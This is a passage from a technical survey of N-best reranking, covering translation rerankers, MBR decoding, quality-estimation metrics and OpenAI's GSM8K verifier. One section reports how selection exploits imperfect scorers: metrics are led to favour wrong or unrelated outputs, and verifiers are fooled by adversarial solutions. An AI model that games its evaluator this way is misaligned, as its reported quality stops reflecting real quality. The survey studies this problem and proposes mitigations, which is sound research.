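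The team tried to correct for this by dividing the parser's probability by the probability of the individual words. The human translations then scored higher than the machine translations for 62% to 72% of the sentences, but BLEU still didn't improve. The oracle translation scored higher than the system's first choice for only 50.4% of the sentences, about what chance would give. A reranker has to choose among machine translations, and a score that separates human translations from machine translations may not help with that.

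The parser also found structure that wasn't there. It had learned from well-formed newspaper sentences, which nearly always have a verb, so it sometimes produced a verb phrase for a string of words without one. The program that labelled parts of speech made similar mistakes, such as labelling "achievements" as a verb in "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", although it had never seen the word used as one. A feature that checked for a missing verb would not have flagged this sentence. Collins's reranker had worked with the same kind of parser, but on sentences written by people.

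### Why the overall gain was small

Och and colleagues thought their tuning method was overfitting. They had only 993 sentences for setting the weights, and the final report describes the method as reliable for fewer than about ten weights, while the original system already had 12. When the team added separate counts of ten very common words and punctuation marks, such as "the" and "of", BLEU fell from 31.6 to 31.1. Adding the same counts as a single total, which needs only one weight, gave 31.7. The trained rerankers with many features also overfit. A perceptron with about 30,000 features based on parts of speech scored 34.2 on its training sentences and 30.9 on the test set.

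The syntactic tools were also poorly suited to the task. The parser was trained on about one million words of annotated text, while the system's language model was trained on about 250 million words. The team suggested that a syntactic feature might need about as much data as the language model to make a significant difference. The parser's training text also differed from the translations, which included headlines without verbs and many ungrammatical sentences.

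BLEU may have understated some of the progress. A feature that counted untranslated content words raised the score by only 0.3 points, which was not significant, but the researchers felt that many of the sentences it changed were much better. Because the team also used BLEU to set the weights, an improvement that barely raised the score would have had little influence on the system. The team wanted better measures of quality and a much larger test set, which could detect smaller gains.

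They also suggested that 1,000 candidates might be too few. This is less likely to be the main reason, because going from 1,024 candidates to 8,192 raised their stricter oracle score by only half a point. Later work also suggests that choosing among the candidates was the harder problem. *Oracle-based Training for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Srivastava, Ma and Way, 2011) describes a 2007 experiment in which researchers added the human translations to the N-best lists. Their reranker put fewer than 25% of these translations first.

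Srivastava and colleagues ran their own test on 2,000 French sentences, with 1,000 English candidates for each. The candidate closest to the human translation ranked first for only 16% of the sentences, and below tenth for 78%. They tried to move these candidates up by changing only the weights of the system's existing features. The better of their two methods raised the METEOR score from 61.80 to 61.87 but lowered BLEU from 32.47 to 31.84.

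## Reranking neural translations with learned scorers and quality metrics

Neural networks worked as rerankers in translation before they could translate well on their own. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) points out that researchers had often used neural language models to rescore N-best lists. In the same year, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks that could translate whole sentences, and also tried them as scorers for an older system's candidates. (Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, went on to co-found OpenAI.)

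The older system translated English into French and scored 33.3 BLEU. Sutskever and colleagues took its lists of 1,000 candidates and averaged each candidate's old score with its log probability under their networks, using equal, untuned weights. One network raised the score to 35.9 BLEU, and five raised it to 36.5. The same five networks scored only 34.8 when translating alone, partly because their vocabulary was fixed at 80,000 French words. The oracle for the lists scored about 45, so reranking closed just over a quarter of the gap between the older system and the oracle.

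### Why wider beams made translations worse

Neural networks soon replaced statistical systems as generators. In the statistical systems, widening the beam had usually improved translations, or at least not made them worse. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems for eight language pairs and found that quality fell beyond a certain beam size for almost all of them. The best size ranged from four for Czech-to-English to about 30 for English-to-Romanian. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that quality usually falls beyond a beam size of about five.

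Koehn and Knowles traced most of the damage from wide beams to translations that were too short. At the first step of the search, a beam of ten drops the empty translation if ten opening words are more probable. A much wider beam keeps it, and by the end it may be more probable than any full translation.

Copies of the source sentence cause a similar problem. Some training data contains untranslated sentences, so a network learns to assign a low probability to starting a copy but a very high probability to each word after that. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that an English-to-French system copied the source 2.6% of the time with a beam of one and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

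Dividing the score by the length helped, but quality still fell with very wide beams, usually beyond 30 to 50. Stahlberg and Byrne also found that widening the beam from 10 to 100 made their search ten times slower and lowered BLEU, while the share of sentences where the search missed the most probable output fell by only four percentage points. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always empty.

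A wide beam is still useful if another scorer is used to choose the final translation, because the list contains more good candidates as well as more bad ones.

### Adding a reverse translation model and a language model

Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, went back to IBM's formula from the 1980s. The "noisy channel" in the title is the idea of treating the source sentence as a garbled version of the translation, which the system has to recover. For a source sentence x and a candidate y, the reranking score is

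log P(y | x) + λ₁ × log P(x | y) + λ₂ × log P(y)

The first term comes from the translation model that generated the list, the second from a model that translates in the reverse direction, and the third from a language model. If all three models were perfect, the last two terms, weighted equally, would rank the candidates exactly as the first does, by Bayes' rule. The extra terms help because real models have different faults, and because the language model can learn from untranslated text. Yee and colleagues trained their language model on 193 million English sentences.

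Their BLEU scores for German to English, on the development set, were:

| Scores used | 5 candidates | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model only | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
| With reverse model | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| With language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| With both | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 |

With 100 candidates, the reverse model alone added 1.3 points and the language model alone 1.5, but together they added 4.0. A language model scores only the English, so it can give a high score to a fluent sentence that leaves out part of the German. The reverse model gives such a sentence a low score, since the missing German words are hard to predict from it. IBM Model 1, the most useful single feature at the 2003 workshop, had helped in the same way.

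On a separate test set, with 50 candidates, the full formula raised the German-to-English score from 34.5 to 37.7. Chinese to English improved less, from 24.4 to 25.6. Yee and colleagues also tried using all three models during the search, but this reached only 36.2 for German to English. When used this way, the reverse model has to predict the whole source from an unfinished translation, and their tests showed that it needs most of the translation to work well. It also has to run separately for every possible next word, so the translation model had to narrow these down first.

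Facebook used the method in the 2019 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. Its system, described in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng, Yee and colleagues, 2019), generated 50 candidates per sentence with an ensemble of large networks. Facebook had entered both directions of each language pair, so it already had the reverse models. The team set the weights and a length penalty by trying random values and keeping those with the best BLEU on earlier test sets.

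Reranking added 1.5 points for German to English, 1.4 for English to German, 1.2 for Russian to English and 0.9 for English to Russian. The smallest gain came with the weakest language model, the Russian one, which was trained on much less text. Human evaluators ranked the system first in all four directions, but reranking was only one reason. For English to German, it accounted for about a quarter of the improvement over the team's baseline, and the rest came from better data, larger networks and combining several models. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) reports that Facebook chose all its submitted translations this way again, and *Facebook AI WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (2021) describes the same formula.

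### A transformer trained to rerank

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to compare candidates, which none of the three models in that formula learns to do. They name the 2004 papers by Shen, Och and their colleagues as their inspiration, and replace the hand-designed features with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer takes the source sentence and one candidate together as input and outputs a single number.

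To train it, they generated 50 candidates for each source sentence and measured the BLEU of each against a human translation. They rescaled these scores so that the best candidate in the list had q = 1 and the worst q = 0, and turned them into target probabilities:

target(i) = exp(qᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ / T)

T controls how much of the probability goes to the best candidates, and they set it to 0.5. For three candidates with q = 1, 0.5 and 0, the targets are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's own scores o become probabilities in the same way, p(i) = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), and training minimises

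Loss = −Σ target(i) × log p(i)

This loss gives a good runner-up a large share of the probability. That suits translation better than Collins's loss, which lowered the scores of all candidates except the best.

The BLEU scores on the test sets were:

| Method | German–English | English–German | Russian–English | English–Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.7 | 26.6 | 34.3 | 6.0 |
| Noisy channel | 30.9 | 29.1 | 36.8 | 6.3 |
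| Trained reranker | 31.5 | 29.0 | 37.1 | 6.4 |
| Both | 31.8 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 6.5 |
| Oracle | 37.4 | 35.9 | 47.0 | 9.5 |

The trained reranker was about as good as the noisy channel and needed roughly half the computation, since it runs one extra model instead of two. Human raters compared the combined method with beam search on 750 German sentences. They rated the combined method's translation higher for 149 sentences and lower for 82, and considered the rest about equal. When they compared it with the noisy channel alone, they rated it higher for 123 sentences and lower for 108.

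Lee and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. On the German-to-English development set, the full method scored 27.6, and 26.8 without pre-training on text in 100 languages. Hiding the source sentence from the reranker lowered the result by only 0.2 points, so most of what the reranker had learned concerned the English. Each candidate's final score also included the translation model's log probability, which does depend on the source. A version that could compare all 50 candidates with one another did no better than one that scored them separately.

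The largest loss, two points, came from training only on the 326,000 human-translated sentence pairs. The full method also used millions of English sentences that a machine had translated back into German. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on a small dataset. Another possible reason, which they don't discuss, is that the generator had already seen the human-translated pairs in training. Roark and Collins had avoided this problem by splitting their data.

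Reranking helped less when the generator was better. When Lee and colleagues trained the translation model on the machine-translated pairs too, the beam search score on the development set rose from 24.7 to 31.6. The reranker then added 1.5 points instead of 2.9, and the noisy channel did slightly better than the reranker.

Lee and colleagues describe their work as an extension of earlier work by Deng and colleagues, who had trained a similar scorer to improve text from a neural language model. Lee and colleagues say the same of a reranker that Naskar and others trained on sampled translations in 2020.

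### Choosing the translation most similar to the others

MBR decoding needs only a measure of similarity between translations, not a trained reranker. Eikema and Aziz tested it with 30 random samples per sentence and METEOR as the measure. The chosen translations scored much higher than single samples. Compared with beam search, METEOR rose from 31.3 to 34.9 for English to Nepali and from 30.3 to 34.8 for English to Sinhala. Between English and German, it fell from 34.9 to 31.5 in one direction and from 39.4 to 37.3 in the other. The gains may be somewhat inflated because METEOR was also used to choose the translations.

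METEOR and BLEU mainly reward matching words, which favours the most common wording. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen". Beam search translated the quoted phrase literally as "with announcement", and the system gave that translation of the sentence a log probability of −2.8. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the system gave their sentences log probabilities below −18.

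Freitag and colleagues therefore used BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of a translation from its similarity to a reference. They used it for MBR decoding with 1,000 samples per sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors in the results, counting five points for a major error, one for a minor error and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The averages per sentence for English to German were:

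| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | Expert error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF (matching letter sequences) | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi (similarity of word meanings) | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
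| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Both versions of BLEURT significantly reduced the errors that experts found, but BLEU fell by up to nine points, so choosing a method by BLEU would have meant rejecting the best one. With the newer version, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. German-to-English translations also improved, but beam search made few errors there to begin with, and the improvement was not significant.

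The method is very slow because 1,000 samples require a million BLEURT comparisons per sentence. However, eight random samples were enough to beat beam search as measured by BLEURT, and comparing all 1,000 candidates with just five others also worked well. The number of good candidates mattered more than the number of samples each was compared with.

The sampling method also matters. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023) tests epsilon sampling, which never draws a token whose probability is below a small threshold and so removes many of the worst candidates. In human evaluations across four language pairs, MBR decoding with these samples did better than beam search and MBR decoding with other sampling methods.

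### Scoring without a reference

Quality estimation (QE) metrics don't need a reference translation. They take only the source sentence and a candidate translation, and predict how highly people would rate the candidate. They are the closest thing in translation to a reward model or verifier.

Fernandes and colleagues compared reranking by QE metrics with MBR decoding in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). They tested four ways to choose, shown here with the number of metric evaluations each would need for 200 candidates:

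| Method | How it chooses | Metric evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reranking | Highest score on one QE metric | 200 |
| Tuned reranking | Weighted sum of four QE metrics and the model's log probability | 800 |
| MBR decoding | Highest average similarity to the other candidates | 40,000 |
| Two stages | Tuned reranking down to 50 candidates, then MBR decoding | 3,300 |

The researchers set the tuned reranker's weights with Och's 2003 method, optimizing COMET or another reference-based metric instead of BLEU. COMET, like BLEURT, is a neural network trained on human ratings. The reranker was therefore still a log-linear model of the kind used in statistical translation, with neural networks as its features.

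Beam search scored competitively with all of these methods on BLEU, and the larger translation models' BLEU scores fell as the lists grew. Reranking and MBR decoding made large gains on COMET and BLEURT. Human raters also usually preferred the translations chosen by these methods to those from beam search, but they did not always give their highest ratings to the method with the best metric scores.

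Freitag and colleagues had got a much worse result from QE reranking. Professional translators rated its output below beam search's, and some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. The candidates probably explain the difference. Freitag and colleagues used 1,000 unrestricted random samples, some of them very bad. Fernandes and colleagues used at most 200 candidates, from beam search or from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words. When Fernandes and colleagues tried unrestricted samples, most of their methods also did worse than beam search.

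### How selection exploits the metric

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favors good translations, but also bad ones that the metric overrates. Suppose one sample in 200 is a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, and the metric wrongly scores it above every good translation. A list of ten samples contains such a sentence about 5% of the time, but a list of 1,000 contains one more than 99% of the time. Reranking the longer list would therefore almost always select an unrelated sentence, even if the metric scored the other 199 in 200 samples correctly.

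Freitag and colleagues' QE experiment shows this happening. They reranked the English-to-German samples with two versions of COMET-QE, the best metrics of this kind in the two most recent evaluations at WMT, and had professional translators rate the results from 0 to 6:

| Method | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
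| Reranking with COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Each version necessarily gave the highest score to the translations it selected. But each also scored the other's selections above the beam search output, so using one version to check the other would not have revealed the over-optimisation. BLEURT did reveal it, scoring both sets well below the beam search output.

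MBR decoding has some protection, because a sentence unrelated to the source usually has little in common with the other samples. This works only if most of the samples are good. Freitag and colleagues repeated their BLEURT experiment with a translation model about a quarter of the size. MBR decoding raised the smaller model's BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Even with the large model, the newer BLEURT gave the chosen translations 79.0 and a professional translator's 75.6, although the experts had found about four times as many errors in the chosen translations.

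In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used selection to find a metric's faults. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between English and German and used COMET to choose among them. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970, three years after it was formed. The selected translation was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". Another selected translation misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene". In cases like these, most of the other samples had the right number or name.

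They then checked all the numbers in about 2,000 sentences. After removing false alarms, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", they found these shares of wrong numbers:

| Metric used for MBR decoding | Wrong numbers (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4 |
| chrF++ | 4.6 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6 |

The 2021 version of COMET was trained on detailed error annotations by experts, but it did much worse on numbers. In an earlier test at WMT, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with the numbers swapped. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, and COMET gives a wrong year too little weight compared with an awkward phrase. The problem may also be partly that COMET was used to compare samples with one another, which it was not designed to do. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead chose samples by their similarity to real human translations, the gap between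 COMET and the older metrics shrank but did not disappear.

Researchers tried to repair COMET by training it on extra examples with wrong numbers and names. The 2020 version's score on an automatic measure of number matching rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German to English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English to German. Beam search, which uses no metric, scored 95.9 and 95.7 respectively. This kind of fault does less harm when people use COMET only to grade beam search output, because beam search makes fewer such mistakes.

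Evaluating translations with a different metric from the one used to select them may not prevent inflated scores. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overestimate the quality of MBR output even when another neural metric chose it. Many of these metrics are trained on the same human ratings, so they are likely to share some faults. The paper also tested MBR decoding with several metrics combined, and human evaluators rated the results above those from a single metric. A translation then has to score well on all the metrics, so one metric's mistake is less likely to determine the choice.

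### Building the scorer into the translation model

Generating a long list and scoring it with a separate network takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have moved the quality estimate into the translation model. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) trains a model to judge its own output. The model still produces a list and picks from it but no longer needs an external quality-estimation metric, and the paper reports translations of the same quality.

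*Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) applies the quality estimate during the search. It extends Tower 7B, a language model specialised in translation, with a component that predicts quality token by token. This component is trained on translations in which experts had marked the errors. Unlike Yee and colleagues' reverse model, it is trained to score partial translations, so it can influence the search before the sentence is complete.

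The 2025 paper compares its method with ordinary N-best reranking, which was therefore still a serious competitor for translation with large language models. The paper tests research systems, and companies may choose their translations differently. The reranker selects translations using one version of the XCOMET metric, and a larger version then grades the results, which may favour reranking. The paper therefore also reports scores from MetricX, a separately developed metric.

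## OpenAI's 2021 verifier for school mathematics

A program can check a solution to a school mathematics problem by comparing its final number with the correct answer, whereas translation metrics such as COMET can only estimate quality. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this check to train one language model to score solutions written by another.

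OpenAI first commissioned a collection of problems called GSM8K, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Surge AI, the data company that gathered most of them, has published the instructions the writers received. Each problem had to take two to eight steps of mental arithmetic and have a whole number as its answer. Writers couldn't reuse a setting, such as a trip to the zoo. They also wrote out a solution to each problem in ordinary sentences.

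In one of the problems, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kg of food a day and two Bulldogs that each eat 3 kg. The solver must find how much food the dogs need in a week, which is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kg.

### The limits of fine-tuning

The obvious approach was fine-tuning, or training an existing language model further on examples of the task. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the human-written solutions and had them write one solution per test problem. Most experiments used a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the largest one, with 175 billion. A calculator program filled in the arithmetic results because the models often got them wrong.

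On the kennel problem, the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model multiplied one German Shepherd's daily food by seven, multiplied the number of Bulldogs by seven, and added the two to get 49. One such mistake is enough to ruin a solution. The model writes from left to right and has no mechanism to go back and correct a mistake, so a solution that goes wrong early rarely reaches the right answer.

Larger models did better, but accuracy improved too slowly with size. If the trend continued, a fine-tuned model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, roughly 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Alternatively, the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times as much training data. Cobbe and colleagues call the parameter estimate a naive extrapolation, and it turned out to be far too pessimistic about language models, but it explains why they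 wanted a method that improved faster.

The OpenAI researchers also found that fine-tuning for longer made the model worse at producing candidate lists. Over 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of test problems that the 6-billion-parameter model solved with a single guess kept rising. But its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 guesses was correct, peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. A model that sees the same solutions repeatedly becomes overconfident, and its guesses become too similar to one another.

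### Training the verifier

The complete method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems for two epochs, while its solutions are still varied.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7, about 750,000 in all.
3. Label each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, for one epoch on these labelled solutions.
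5. For each new problem, sample 100 solutions from the generator, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

The generator and verifier were normally the same size. The verifier started as a copy of the fine-tuned generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a verifier evaluates solutions better if it already models how the generator writes.

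The labels are easy to produce but imperfect. A solution that adds 2 and 2 when it should multiply them still reaches the right number and gets a label of 1. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions with faulty reasoning would count as correct. Correct solutions should be marked wrong less often, although they estimated that just under 2% of the problems were wrong or ambiguous.

The 750,000 solutions also came from problems that the generator had just been trained on. Roark, Collins and their colleagues had avoided this by splitting their data. Cobbe and colleagues instead relied on stopping the generator's training early, and they kept the verifier as a separate network partly so that the generator would not overfit. Two epochs were probably too few for the generator to memorise many solutions, so the overlap may have done little harm, but they did not measure its effect.

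### A score after every token

A verifier needs to output only one number for each finished solution. Cobbe and colleagues had theirs output a number after every token instead. They reserved one token in the vocabulary that never occurs in a solution. At each position t, the language model calculates a raw score zₜ for every token it might write next, including this reserved one. The verifier's prediction is

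vₜ = a × zₜ + b

where zₜ is the raw score of the reserved token, and a and b are two extra parameters set during training. The rest of the network keeps its usual structure, so the verifier can still predict text as well as grade it.

If y is the solution's label, training minimises the squared error (vₜ − y)² over all the tokens in the solution. The label is the same at every position, even before the solution has made its first mistake. This sounds unreasonable, but it gives the early predictions a useful meaning. Suppose that 30% of the solutions with a certain opening reach the right answer. A prediction v at that point then has an expected error of

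0.3 × (v − 1)² + 0.7 × v²

which is smallest at v = 0.3. The verifier therefore learns to estimate the chance of success given what the generator has written so far. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, an estimate of future reward is called a value function, and Cobbe and colleagues describe the verifier as a value function at the level of tokens.

The researchers printed some solutions with each token coloured by its score. In one, the score indicates uncertainty at first, then rises as the correct steps accumulate. In another, it drops after the solution says that someone spent $64, when the total was $64 + $16 + $8 = $88. A third solution reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning and gets a low score, although the training procedure would have labelled it correct. A fourth gets a high score even though it subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong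 jewel. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the verifier is right.

The verifier that scored every token learned more slowly than the one that scored only the finished solution, but it ended up more accurate. The simpler version soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting success throughout the solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than memorise the correct answers to the training problems.

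Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, which makes memorising harder. With 20% dropout, the version that scored only finished solutions reached about the same accuracy as the one that scored every token. Much of the benefit of the token scores therefore seems to have come from reducing overfitting, which other methods can also do.

### The added language-modelling loss

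The verifier also continued to practise writing solutions. Its training loss was a plain sum of two parts:

Loss = verifier loss + language-modelling loss

The second part of the loss is the ordinary training loss of a language model, which falls as the model gives higher probability to each next token of the human-written solutions. The training data was split equally between grading and writing. Since there were 100 sampled solutions for every human-written one, the program repeated each human-written solution 100 times. Both losses applied only to the solution, not to the problem.

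Verifiers trained with both a grading loss and a language-modelling loss did better than those trained only to grade. This is probably because a 0 or 1 for a whole solution carries little information, whereas the language-modelling loss provides a target at every token. Training with the language-modelling loss also meant that the verifier could have written solutions itself, although OpenAI didn't sample from it.

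### A small model with a verifier against a large one without

When trained on the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier solved slightly more test problems than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model did with a single solution per problem. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equivalent to making the model 30 times larger.

That comparison leaves out the computation needed to answer each problem. The 6-billion-parameter system generated 100 solutions and then ran a second model of the same size on all of them. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, and the solutions are equally long, the small system used 2 × 100 × 6 = 1,200 units per problem, against 175 for the large model. That is about seven times as much computation per problem, though training the small system took far less. Speech recognition had usually done the opposite,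 running a slow model on a short list.

With few training problems, plain fine-tuning did better than the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues think that a verifier trained on a small set learns to recognise the right answers to those particular problems before it learns anything general about good reasoning. As the training set grew, verification improved faster than fine-tuning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems to overtake fine-tuning than the 6-billion-parameter ones did, but that result comes from a single training run.

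OpenAI announced that its system solved nearly twice as many problems as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset, and the system scored 55% on the same problems.

The method could still fail on simple questions. In one problem, someone spends $27,000 on books for three schools at $500 per 100 books, and the question is how many books each school gets. The right answer is 1,800, but the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier answered 18 because it counted each bundle of 100 as a single book. The 175-billion-parameter model with a verifier made the same mistake and also multiplied by three instead of dividing, so it got 162.

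### Too many samples, and a vote among the best

Cobbe and colleagues then gave the 6-billion-parameter verifier longer lists of solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. The list of 3,200 contained at least as many correct solutions as the list of 400, so the drop came from the verifier's ranking. The researchers attribute this to a long search eventually finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which are wrong solutions with very high scores. This is over-optimisation, as with the translation metrics. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions in most experiments because this gave most of the benefit with a moderate amount of computation.

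Part of the damage can be undone with a vote. Instead of returning the top solution, the program takes the few highest-ranked ones and returns the final answer that occurs most often among them. Suppose that the five best solutions to the kennel problem have these scores:

| Rank | Verifier score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 147 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 147 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 56 |
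| 5 | 0.88 | 147 |

Choosing the top solution gives 49, while a vote among all five gives 147. A wrong answer can win the vote only if the verifier gives high scores to several solutions that reach it, and different mistakes usually lead to different numbers.

The vote worked best when it counted only the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. Counting more solutions protects better against a single overrated one but gives the verifier's ranking less influence. If every solution is counted, the ranking has no influence, and the method becomes the plain majority vote that other researchers proposed soon afterwards.

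### Which model should be larger

Cobbe and colleagues also tried generators and verifiers of different sizes. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. A verifier much smaller than the generator was still effective. They suggest that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one generator's solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly.

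The comparison fits this suggestion but is weak evidence for it. A larger generator puts more correct solutions on the list, so even a poor verifier would choose correctly more often. A better test of how thoroughly verifiers check solutions would be to give verifiers of several sizes the same lists and measure how close each comes to the oracle.

### GSM8K today

These results are now of historical interest. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed leading models at around 98% to 99% on GSM8K in spring 2026, with Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 first at 99.7%. Models far from the frontier do nearly as well. PrismML reports 96.06% for a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, according to LLM Reference, another such website. If just under 2% of the problems are faulty, models have almost no room left to improve on this benchmark.

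In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found that on 29 of them the top five models' scores were too close to distinguish the models reliably.

High scores on a public test can also come from problems that leaked into the training data. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned new problems in the same style. Researchers at Apple tested understanding in 2024 by adding irrelevant remarks to problems, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with newly written remarks and at first found a similar drop, but many of the remarks could reasonably have changed the answer. Once the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 117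 of 945 questions, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points for GPT-4o and newer models, which was within the margin of error. This result is less precise than the original because the sample is smaller, but it suggests that the earlier failures had more to do with the questions than with the models' arithmetic.

### Nichols, Gao and Gomez: ranking story continuations

Cobbe and colleagues name two earlier methods that, like theirs, train a language model to select among many completions. The older is from *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (Nichols, Gao and Gomez, 2020), which describes a game in which a system and a person write a story together, taking turns to add a sentence. Nichols and Gomez worked at Honda's research institute in Japan, and the goal was for robot companions and on-screen characters to play the game.

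Their generator was GPT-2-large, an earlier OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned on stories from books and an online writing forum. Its sentences were often incoherent. Beam search is unsuited to open-ended writing, and a larger model would have needed much more memory, so they sampled several continuations and trained a second GPT-2 model to choose one. This "sample-and-rank" approach let them trade computing time for quality by changing the number of samples.

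To get training data, the researchers paid crowd workers to play. At each of the system's turns, the worker saw ten possible continuations and picked the best. One of the ten was a meaningless string of words, and they discarded the whole story if the worker chose it. They collected 2,200 stories and used 2,000 of them for training, with about ten choices in each.

The ranker reads the story so far and one candidate continuation, and outputs a score. As in Lee and colleagues' translation reranker, the scores of all the candidates are converted to probabilities, and training raises the probability of the continuation that the worker chose. The researchers added artificial examples from the forum stories, in which the ranker had to score the real next sentence above nine sentences from later in the same story.

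On new stories, the ranker's first choice matched the worker's 23.3% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. This is low, but several continuations can be equally good, and two workers might choose differently. In a second test, workers judged whether continuations were acceptable at all. They accepted 39.8% of the fine-tuned generator's sentences and 62% of those the ranker chose. The 62% figure comes from only 100 sentences, so its margin of error is nearly ten points, but the improvement of about 22 points is much larger.

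The ranker learned from people's preferences, so it was closer to a reward model than to a verifier. OpenAI's method kept the sampling and ranking but replaced the workers' choices with a check of the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues thank Leo Gao, the second author of the storytelling paper, for feedback on their paper.

### Shen and colleagues: generating and ranking equations

The other predecessor, *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the same year and was even closer to OpenAI's method. It also applied reranking to mathematics word problems. (The lead author, Jianhao Shen of Peking University, is not the Shen who worked on translation reranking in 2004.) Cobbe and colleagues describe the paper as concurrent work with "many fundamental similarities" to their own.

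The solutions in this system are bare formulas. For example, if a project takes 12 workers 25 days, the solution for the number of workers needed to finish it in 20 days is 25 × 12 / 20. The program replaces the numbers with placeholders, so the model only has to produce the structure of the calculation. As in Cobbe and colleagues' work, the motive was that one small error in a formula makes the answer wrong, but ordinary language-model training does not teach the model to tell a correct formula from a nearly correct one.

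A single network, the multilingual model mBART, both generates formulas and ranks them. Training minimises the sum of a generation loss and a ranking loss. The ranker's examples come from two sources:

- Beam search with the current generator produces ten formulas, which include its typical mistakes.
- Small edits to the correct formula produce others. The program writes the formula as a tree and then adds an operation, deletes a number, changes a number or operator, or swaps two sides.

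The program calculates the result of every formula and labels the formula correct if the result matches the known answer. Swapping the two sides of an addition, for instance, therefore leaves a formula correct. After each epoch, the program makes a new set of examples because the generator's mistakes change as it improves.

The main test used Math23K, a collection of about 23,000 Chinese problems. The best earlier system had an accuracy of 78.4%. The results for different versions were:

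| Version | Accuracy on Math23K (%) |
|---|---|
| Generator trained alone | 80.8 |
| Generator and ranker trained separately | 83.2 |
| Trained together, without using the ranker to choose | 83.4 |
| Trained together, ranker chooses | 85.4 |

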